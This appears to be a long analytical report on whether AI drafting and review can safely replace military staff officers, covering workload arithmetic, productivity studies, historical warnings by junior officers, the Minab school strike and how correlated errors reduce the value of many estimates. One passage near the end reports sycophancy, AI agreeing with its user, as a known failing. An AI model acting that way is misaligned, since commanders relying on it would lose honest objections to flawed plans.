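AI models can solve some problems they have not seen before. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels and had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments. A model also could not solve an open mathematical problem by looking up the answer.

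The Taiwan exercise was always weak evidence for the claim, because Taiwan is a familiar consideration in a crisis between the United States and China, and models' training text covers it extensively. Donovan failed to raise it when nobody had mentioned it. MA-Bench suggests that current models still often make this kind of mistake, since they miss two thirds of the judgements that the documents do not state explicitly.

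New situations are also harder to handle in war than in a game or a proof. A player who tries a wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 sees what happens and can try something else, and a mathematician can check a proof. A division that crosses a river at the wrong place may not get another attempt, and its enemy is trying to mislead it. So far there is good evidence that models can handle new problems when they get quick, accurate feedback, but little evidence on whether they can do so in war. Human planners have no proven record in unprecedented situations either.

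The human biases have probably changed least. None of these 2026 tests measured whether officers defer too much to current models, and better models could reduce or worsen the problem. Anchoring on a first plan does less harm when the plan is better. But people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, and the remaining mistakes are harder to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

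Omissions are especially hard to catch by reading a draft, because every sentence in it may be true. An officer is much more likely to notice that a brief leaves out the condition of the bridges if he has already listed what the crossing needs. A staff could have each section write its own short estimate before opening the AI's version, then compare the two. This would follow Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think first. Of the three CSIS designs, it would work only with the Networked Staff, because the other two don't keep someone in each section to write the estimate.

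## Whether AI reduces staff work or increases the demand for it

An army can safely cut a staff only if the staff has less work to do. Faster drafting does not guarantee this, because total work also depends on how many documents the staff produces and how long people take to check them:

hours of work = number of products × (hours to draft each + hours to check each)

Suppose a logistics section writes ten briefs a week, and each takes four hours to draft and one to check. With AI, drafting takes half an hour, but checking takes an hour and a half because nobody in the section wrote the text or knows where its figures came from.

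| Situation | Briefs a week | Drafting hours | Checking hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| With AI, same number of briefs | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| With AI, more briefs | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |

The section saves 30 hours a week if it still produces ten briefs, but nothing if it produces 25. The saving disappears when output reaches 2.5 times the original number of briefs, which is the old time per brief divided by the new time.

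AI also shifts work from drafting to checking. If captains draft and majors check, AI cuts the captains' work on the original ten briefs by seven eighths but increases the majors' work by half. An army that looked only at drafting time would remove captains when it needed more people who could check briefs.

The formula also leaves out reading time. If eight people each spend 15 minutes reading a brief, that adds two hours per brief, which AI drafting does not reduce. The weekly total is then 70 hours before AI and 40 after, and the saving disappears at about 17 briefs a week instead of 25.

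### Why a staff might produce more

When another course of action takes planners a day to draft, a commander has a reason not to ask for one. If AI can draft one in seconds, the commander may ask for five, and every section then has to work out whether it can support each one. Some of this extra work is worth doing, such as the war game that divisions often skip. But if staff use the hours AI frees up for war games, the army cannot also cut the posts that provide those hours.

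Higher headquarters may also ask for more staff work. Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). That growth came before language models were in general use, so AI did not cause it. It happened even though the reports were slow to write, probably because the people who ask for them do not have to write them. AI makes reports faster to write, so the Pentagon can less easily refuse a request on the grounds that it would take too much staff time.

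Subordinate units have to read what the staff sends them. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes a similar problem in science, where AI produces papers faster than people can read them. Kostakos expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers. The military equivalent would be a division that uses AI to write a longer order and a brigade that uses AI to shorten it again.

The amount of incoming data is growing as well. Heininger (2025) writes in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that AI can reduce the time soldiers spend sorting data from a "constantly expanding range" of sources. If the sources multiply quickly enough, AI may only keep the workload steady.

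Staffs can hide the extra work by checking less. If the majors in the example still have only 15 hours a week for checking when the number of briefs reaches 25, each brief gets 36 minutes instead of 90. The section would then record 27.5 hours of work and an apparent saving of 22.5 hours, all of it from reduced checking.

### What military users report

Most military evidence consists of estimates by people who use or promote the tools. In April 2026, the 1st Armored Division's chief logistics officer said that using AI for first drafts of operation orders cuts preparation time by roughly five days (Moore, 2026, *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*). It is unclear whether she meant five days of someone's work or an order ready five days sooner. The division's operations section uses AI to summarise commanders' meetings, which saves writing time but does not shorten the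 meetings. Mike Pierce, an operations officer, said people still had to refine the final products and that it would be "irresponsible" to assume the AI was accurate enough.

Some of the division's other examples look like new work. Its personnel section used AI to analyse thousands of pay records, which would have taken weeks by hand, and then wrote a guide for commanders on the most common pay problems. This may well have helped soldiers, but if the section would never have done the analysis by hand, AI saved it no time.

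During the war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists beside its operations staff. They built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One app picked out the State Department cables that affected the command's work. Another summarised the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that the command's chief data officer said had previously occupied four or five people for hours.

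That is probably a real saving, because the command needed the summary every day with or without AI. But the comparison covers only the time to compile it, not the time specialists spent building the apps or the time needed to maintain those still in use. The command's leader, General Randall Reed, has also warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). If he is right, a summary that takes 15 seconds to produce may still need a careful check.

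A Pentagon task force says it has cut some workflows in the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg from days to minutes. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the LinkedIn post that made this claim. The claim does not include the number of hours saved.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If this were true of all 1,400 reports, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, equal to about 131 full-time jobs in a department of roughly three million people. But Michael was giving an example at a think tank event, and Rogelberg notes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good.

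The Army's largest figure is also a calculation. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article that the AI platform wrote about itself, reports that the Army used the platform to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The article calculates that a person would have needed 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, at ten minutes per description. But that person would have to work day and night, and at 2,080 hours a year the job would take 24 years. The Army might never have paid anyone to do it.

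The Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil measure use, not time saved. In September 2026 an official said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week another count put the number of users in a single week at more than two million (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* estimates productivity gains of up to 17 per cent, but it got this figure by applying the results of civilian studies to military jobs.

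The US Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge uses a better method. It asks commands to time a routine task without and then with AI, check the quality and record the results centrally, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. The challenge measures the time per product but not the number of products. The Navy also tells people to "reinvest" the time they save, AFCEA reports. That may be good for the Navy, but saving time does not make a post unnecessary if its holder spends that time on other work.

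Officials disagree less about which tasks AI suits. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) that automated target recognition had lifted "a huge burden" from analysts, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". An army could therefore need fewer people to look through images but still need people to work out what the enemy intends.

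### What civilian studies measured

The best evidence on how AI affects office workers' time comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into email, meeting and document software. Dillon and Jaffe, who work for Microsoft's research division, studied 7,137 workers for six months in 2023 and 2024, and gave half of them the tool. People who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. Among everyone given access, including those who did not use it, email time fell by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

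Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that, in a 2026 revision of the study, Copilot saved about two hours a week for people who used it and 1.4 hours for everyone who had access. The revision found no clear change in the number of tasks people did, but they worked less outside regular hours, so some of the saved time seems to have become rest. More rest would help an exhausted division staff, but it would not free any posts.

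If each of the 580 people in a division headquarters saved 1.4 hours a week, the total would be 812 hours, or the work of about 20 people at 40 hours each. But no single person would have become unnecessary, so to cut 20 people the division would have to rearrange work across many different jobs. Copilot has improved since 2024, so newer versions may save more time. The result for meetings may be more durable, because shortening a meeting, unlike answering email faster, takes more than one person.

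Studies of software development cover much more recent tools and show what can happen to the people who check the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and the study period included the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The average active developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 by April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

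He and colleagues did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so they compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and used coworkers who had not adopted it to account for changes that affected everyone. They attribute an increase of about 50 per cent to individual developers' use of AI. Some of the remaining increase may also come from AI, but they cannot tell how much from the data.

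The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers covered much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many defects.

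The developers did not work less either. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The company had asked for more output and got it, and a military headquarters that wanted faster planning could easily do the same.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from early autocomplete to agents that work alone. Gains were smaller for more finished products.

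| What developers produced | After adopting all the AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues think the gains from AI shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare each release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means neither can easily replace the other.

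A simple version of the model shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the number of AI drafts and H the human effort at the next stage, both measured relative to their starting levels, and give them equal weight:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, doubling the drafts raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited number of drafts raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, and a military staff may not behave like a software team. But the model is a reason to doubt that ten times as many draft plans would produce close to ten times as many usable ones.

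### Whether AI can do the checking too

If AI could check as well as a person, the limit would mostly disappear. Scientific peer review offers some evidence on whether it can. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the participants who responded to a survey, 54 per cent judged the AI reviews useful, but 49 per cent thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

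*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. A panel of three AI reviewers identified 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the humans' specific criticisms. About 82 per cent of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

On this evidence, a staff that adds an AI reviewer should catch more mistakes, but somebody has to deal with the extra points it raises. A staff that replaces its human checkers with AI would save more time but lose many of the criticisms those people would have made. Better models may reduce that loss, and AI is already good at routine checks, such as whether the fuel figures in two annexes agree.

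### Abolishing products

A commander can keep demand from growing. If the chief of staff in the earlier example limits the logistics section to ten briefs a week, the section keeps the 30 hours it saved, however quickly AI can produce drafts. Abolishing five of those briefs would save another ten hours, whereas before AI it would have saved 25. Many headquarters could probably abolish some of their briefs or orders, judging by Storr's example of the planners in Afghanistan whose orders seldom changed anything.

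Commanders can abolish only the reports that they or their subordinates request. In August 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates froze the number of reports the Pentagon required internally and ordered that each one state its cost. He could not impose the same freeze on Congress. According to DefenseScoop (2026), when a short-staffed Pentagon team owed Congress a report in 2026, the official Jacob Glassman told the team to use GenAI.mil because he was not willing to refuse Congress. The team told him it was their best report in five years. AI had helped fewer people do the work, but it had also made it easier to keep producing a report that Congress might not have needed.

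Shared data could remove the need for some reports. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division built tools that show its commanders live data on its people and equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. The battalion's executive officer says the tools reduce "monotonous staff work", but he did not say how many hours they save or name a report that the unit had stopped writing. If the brigade can look up how many vehicles work, the battalion would not need to send a daily report. But the brigade may also start asking why some vehicles don't work, which would give the battalion's staff new questions to answer.

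The Pentagon's Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This saves people from looking in several places, but they may not write fewer briefs from what they find.

An army could test whether a cap works before removing anyone. It could freeze a division's list of products for six months, record the hours people spend drafting, checking and reading them, and cut posts only if the total falls and stays down. It would also need to choose carefully which products to abolish. A daily slide that repeats the previous day's figures is an easy choice. A section's running estimate also records an officer's judgement, which may contradict the plan, though the estimate may look just as redundant once an AI can write one from the same data.

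## How running estimates and junior officers' objections catch errors

A running estimate is most useful when it contradicts the plan. Suppose planners want their division to cross a river at dawn and take a town 40 kilometres beyond it by evening. Several people outside the plans cell could show that this won't work, and most of them are lieutenants, captains or majors. Whether an army can safely do without them depends on what they know that the commander doesn't and the databases don't contain, and on how often anyone listens to them.

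### Where a staff can stop a flawed plan

The logistics section checks the fuel. Say the attack needs 400,000 litres on the far bank by evening. The supply database lists 40 tanker trucks that carry 10,000 litres each, and the planners assume two trips, which gives 800,000 litres. The captain who keeps the logistics estimate has just heard from the workshop that 12 of the trucks need parts. She also knows that empty trucks can't come back over the bridge until two-way traffic opens, so each can make only one trip. That leaves 280,000 litres, so the attack would stall before it reached the town.

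An AI agent could do this calculation faster than the captain, and it might also spot the traffic rule if it had the whole plan. It could allow for the broken trucks only if someone had entered them in the database.

In the war game, an intelligence officer plays the enemy. He knows which enemy positions on the map come from a photograph taken that morning and which come from a three-day-old report, although the symbols look the same. Unlike the planners, he is trying to make the plan fail. A language model can play the enemy too, but if the same model drafted the plan, it may overlook the same things in both roles.

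Medical and legal officers object on grounds that planners seldom have in mind. The medical planner may point out that ambulances can't return over a one-way bridge, so the wounded on the far bank will depend on helicopters, which can't land in the smoke that hides the crossing. A military lawyer may recognise that a building on the target list was a clinic last month, when she dealt with a complaint about it.

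The units that carry out the plan can also catch errors in it. US Army units normally brief an order back to the commander who issued it, once right after receiving it and again after making their own plans. A lieutenant in the bridging company who has driven the approach road might ask where his trucks can turn round. That question is easier for a lieutenant to ask than "will this work?", and it can expose the same flaw.

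An army could put much of this knowledge into a database, and sensors already report some of it, such as fuel levels. Doubts are harder to record. If a battalion reports that all its vehicles work, the captain may discount the report because the battalion said the same last month and then its vehicles broke down on the road. She might tell a colleague this but would probably not type it into a system that the battalion's commander can read.

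### From noticing a problem to changing the plan

For an objection to correct an error in a plan, someone has to notice the error, tell somebody, get a serious hearing and persuade the commander to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the staff corrects only 41 per cent of the errors in its plans (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Much of the research on these steps comes from airlines and hospitals, which also have steep hierarchies. For a 2012 study, Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who said they had kept quiet in about half of the situations in which they thought they should speak. In a 1971 flight simulator experiment, Harper, Kidera and Cullen had captains pretend to become incapacitated during the final approach. In roughly a quarter of the runs, the copilot did not take over and the simulated plane hit the ground.

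Real accidents fit this pattern, though less clearly. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of them, although captains and copilots usually take turns. Copilots may hesitate to correct a captain, but captains may also choose to fly the most difficult landings themselves.

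Rank affects whose views are accepted as well as who speaks. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave a short arithmetic puzzle to US Air Force bomber crews. Crews adopted the right answer 94 per cent of the time when the pilot had it, 80 per cent when the navigator had it, and 63 per cent when a gunner, who ranked lowest, had it. The puzzle had nothing to do with flying, so the pilots' greater experience was no reason to prefer their answers.

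Two experiments with nurses suggest that people are more willing to object when they know the subject and can talk to colleagues. In 1966 Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were ready to give it. Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, using a drug the nurses knew well and allowing them to talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Attitudes in hospitals had also changed in between, which may explain some of the difference. But an officer alone in a reduced section, checking an AI's estimate in a field he barely knows, is closer to the position of the nurses in 1966.

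A leader's manner can greatly affect whether juniors object. Salazar and colleagues (2014) put 55 medical students through a simulated operation in which the surgeon was about to make a mistake. Among students the surgeon had encouraged to speak, 82 per cent objected, compared with 30 per cent of those the surgeon had discouraged. If officers respond similarly, a general could get that kind of improvement without adding or removing posts.

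### Israel's warnings in 1973 and 2023

In the autumn of 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 October that the exercise might be cover for an attack. He wrote a second paper two days later. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, left the warning out of the command's report because it contradicted the view at intelligence headquarters. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, revealed the episode in 1974.

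Siman-Tov noticed the danger and spoke up, but one layer of review stopped his warning, so the case supports flattening a staff more than it supports keeping a large one. However, his papers probably would not have changed the outcome even if they had reached the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. Zeira's analysts already had plenty of evidence of Egyptian preparations, but they explained it away because they believed Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft and missiles that could threaten Israel's interior.

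In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned by email that a Hamas training exercise closely matched an attack plan that Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. The New York Times described the emails that November. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but thought the scenario was imaginary, and she replied that it was a plan to start a war. On 7 October Hamas carried out an attack much like the one in the plan, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people.

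The analyst's warning got further than Siman-Tov's because the colonel read and answered it. Israel also had a "devil's advocate" unit, set up after the 1973 war to challenge the prevailing assessment. Neither she nor the unit could change senior officers' minds.

### What Urquhart saw before Arnhem

Major Brian Urquhart was 25 and the chief intelligence officer of the British airborne corps when the Allies planned to seize several Dutch bridges in September 1944. He feared that German armour was resting near the furthest one, at Arnhem. By his own account, he ordered low-level aerial photographs, which showed tanks, and took them to the corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who played them down. The corps's senior doctor then told Urquhart that he was exhausted and sent him on leave. The operation began on 17 September, and troops from two SS panzer divisions helped to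 defeat the British at Arnhem.

Historians have had trouble confirming what the photographs showed. Several extensive searches failed to find them, according to *Air Reconnaissance Conservation and Curatorial Policy*, an article on a website about RAF reconnaissance. The article calls a cover-up unlikely, because the RAF prioritised preserving strategic photographs over tactical ones. A companion article, *Plotting Diagrams from Arnhem Air Reconnaissance Missions*, describes a flight that photographed tanks in the Deelerwoud, a forest north of Arnhem, on 12 September. Only one report by photographic interpreters has turned up that clearly places an armoured vehicle in the area before the operation. According to *Imagery Interpretation*, it describes a single "probable" vehicle, photographed on 13 September on the road to Apeldoorn.

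Later researchers have suggested that the tanks in the forest were older models from a training unit, not the SS divisions. Urquhart may therefore have been right about the danger based on pictures of the wrong tanks. Intercepted signals and the Dutch resistance had also pointed to German armour. Nobody reviewed Urquhart's warning before it reached Browning, who saw the evidence himself and still went ahead.

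### Good and bad objections before D-Day

General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Normandy landings, had three groups of forecasters, from Britain's Met Office, the Royal Navy and the US Army Air Forces. His chief weather adviser, Group Captain James Stagg, had to reconcile their forecasts. The Americans, who relied heavily on past weather maps that resembled the current one, thought the weather on 5 June, the planned date, would be good enough. The Met Office's forecasters expected strong winds and low cloud. Stagg advised against 5 June, Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day, and the 5th was stormy. The landings went ahead during a brief improvement in the weather on the 6th.

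The participants' memoirs conflict, and historians still argue about which forecasters deserve the credit. But if Eisenhower had relied on the American group alone, he would probably have sent the fleet into bad weather. Stagg's role also shows that a middle layer can improve advice. He questioned the forecasters, weighed their disagreement and gave Eisenhower a usable answer, whereas Gedaliah suppressed a junior officer's warning.

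Some of the most valuable information came from people far below any of these officers. Maureen Flavin, a post office clerk on Ireland's west coast, took weather readings that showed a sharp fall in pressure. The forecasters took her figures seriously enough to verify them, and someone telephoned from England to ask her to check and repeat them.

Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the invasion's air forces, made the best-known mistaken objection. On 30 May he urged Eisenhower to cancel the American airborne drops behind Utah beach because he expected to lose about half the paratroopers and 70 per cent of the gliders. Eisenhower asked him to put the objection in writing, thought it over alone and kept the drops, because he believed the beach landing would be too risky without them. The drops scattered men over a wide area and many died, but the Allies lost fewer than one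 in thirty of the planes carrying the paratroopers. Leigh-Mallory later admitted he had been wrong.

Eisenhower could consider one such objection carefully. If a staff raised twenty a day, most of them mistaken, its commander would soon stop listening. AI reviewers carry the same risk because they can produce almost any number of objections.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these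 accounts rest mostly on anonymous officials.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. Commanders never received the note. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

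Commanders did receive a more general warning. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the commanders knew that some of their information was old but not that this building was a school. Another analyst might have told them it was, whereas they would probably have bypassed another automatic alert.

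The evidence about AI is more mixed. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the software, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. An army that replaces officers with software could easily make the same mistake, because people often do checks that are in nobody's job description.

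Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a different conclusion in March, before most of these details emerged. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures, or had failed to enter public information about the school into the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings found the school. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. An automated comparison of old and new images might well have saved the school, if somebody had set it up and a commander had acted on the result.

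### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had also removed most of the people whose job was to prevent such strikes. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon once had about 200 people working to reduce civilian harm and that roughly 90 per cent of this effort was gone. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. A US official told NPR (2026) that the command had only one person doing this work. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist, put the team at a third of its former strength, with the heaviest losses among planners and staff in the cells that direct strikes. These figures may be compatible, since one person plus two or three replacements would be about a third of ten.

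Before an attack, this staff would have mapped where civilians lived and worked, and updated the list of places that US forces must not strike. Former members believe they could have made a difference in Iran, which is plausible because checking whether a building is a school was close to their main job. But they are judging a programme they worked for, and nobody has published evidence that any of the missing staff would have reviewed this target. It is also unclear whether the school was already on the no-strike list, or whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target.

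Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate when they needed to act quickly. Hegseth cut the programme as part of his emphasis on "lethality", so the case involves removing specialists rather than replacing them with AI.

The military was slow to learn from the strike too. Cohen's sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant intelligence after a strike like this, but by early July nobody had ordered it to. A US official told him that an independent investigation had replaced the review. The year before, the agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, analysts could reasonably have concluded that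 reporting unwelcome findings could hurt their careers.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

### Whether a smaller team argues more openly

Siman-Tov's case supports Storr's complaint that officers in the senior layers often tell the commander what he wants to hear. Some psychology research also suggests that people in larger groups are less likely to raise the alarm. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. 85 per cent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. A captain on a staff of 580 can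 easily assume that somebody else has already mentioned the fuel.

Small teams can also suppress dissent. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink partly from President Kennedy's small, close circle of advisers, who approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that people dissent more readily when they have an ally. People often repeated an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the group gave it, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Cutting a section from two officers to one removes a colleague who might have supported the other's objection.

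A smaller staff could therefore correct more errors or fewer, depending on how much each step changes. If it notices 60 per cent of its errors instead of 80 per cent, but each of the three later steps now succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it would correct 44 per cent of them, slightly more than the 41 per cent in the earlier example. If it noticed only half, it would correct 36 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates in a real headquarters, but the example suggests that which officers leave matters more than how many. Removing a colonel who filters a captain's warnings may help, but removing the captain could leave nobody to raise them.

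AI could catch some of the errors that a smaller staff would miss, especially when the facts are already in a database. It also has no career at stake, so it can present an awkward point to a general as easily as to a lieutenant. But Albergotti lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among AI's well-known failings. A commander can also dismiss an alert with a click, which is much easier than ignoring a lawyer in the room who refuses to sign.

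### Errors that leave no record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often staff objections work, because historians and inquiries mostly study disasters. They search the files for someone who predicted what happened and usually find one. The same files may hold dozens of warnings about things that never happened. A fair count would need cases of all four kinds below.

| | Commander acted | Commander did not act |
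|---|---|---|
| Objection was right | The Met Office's forecast for 5 June 1944 | The Israeli analyst's warning of July 2023 |
| Objection was wrong | Israel's alert in spring 1973 | Leigh-Mallory on the airborne drops |

In spring 1973, Israel's military leaders prepared for an Egyptian attack that Zeira considered unlikely. No attack came, which strengthened his reputation before he made the same judgement in October. The spring alarm may not have been false, since Egypt may have postponed its attack.

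Staff officers' most common corrections are probably too small to appear in any history. When a logistics captain corrects the fuel estimate before a briefing, the plan works and no one records the correction. An instructor at the Army War College noticed that his class had left out Taiwan, but this is on record only because he was there to study mistakes. Counting the documents that junior officers produce would not capture these corrections.

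Exercises could measure how well staffs catch such errors. Evaluators could plant errors in a draft plan, such as a tank route over a bridge that cannot carry tanks or a clinic on the target list, and give the same plan to a full staff, a smaller staff and a smaller staff with AI. For each error, they would record whether anyone noticed it, raised it, was listened to and got the plan changed. They should also include some sound decisions that look wrong, to see how often each staff talks its commander out of a good decision.

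## What happens to errors when one model replaces many estimates

An exercise with planted errors would also show whether the officers on a staff miss the same errors or different ones. If one officer overlooks the broken fuel trucks and another overlooks the clinic on the target list, the staff can still catch both. If everyone overlooks the trucks, eight officers are no better than one at catching that error. An AI model may be more accurate than any officer it replaces, but the army then has one set of blind spots where it used to have several that only partly overlapped.

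### Averaging estimates

Suppose eight officers each estimate how many hours a division will take to cross a river. None of them consistently guesses too high or too low, but each is typically wrong by six hours. If the commander averages the eight estimates, the high ones partly cancel out the low ones.

How much they cancel depends on r, the correlation between the officers' errors. It is 0 if knowing one officer's error is no help in predicting another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Statisticians measure the spread of errors by the variance, which is the average squared error. Let each officer's variance be V. The sum of n errors then has a variance of nV, plus rV for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of officers. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

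variance of the average = V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, the average of m estimates would have a variance of V/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates, meaning how many independent ones the correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, set out the general result that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. The eight officers provide much less information than eight independent sources would.

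| Correlation between errors | What eight estimates are worth | Typical error of their average | Most that any number of estimates could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.1 hours | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 hours | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 hours | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/r, the formula's limit as n grows. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand officers would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

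The formula alone does not determine whether a model should replace the officers, because that depends on how strongly their errors correlate and how accurate the model is. A model that is typically wrong by three hours would beat the officers' average if their errors correlate at 0.2, and one that is typically wrong by four and a half hours would be good enough if they correlate at 0.6. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the officers share. If they all learned from a manual that puts crossing times four hours too low, averaging their estimates does not remove that error.

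### Catching a flaw

A commander can average several officers' estimates of time or fuel, but only one officer has to notice a flaw in a plan for the staff to catch it. Suppose each of eight officers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent, so the staff catches it about 94 per cent of the time. A model that notices 60 per cent of such flaws catches twice as many as any one officer but fewer than the eight together.

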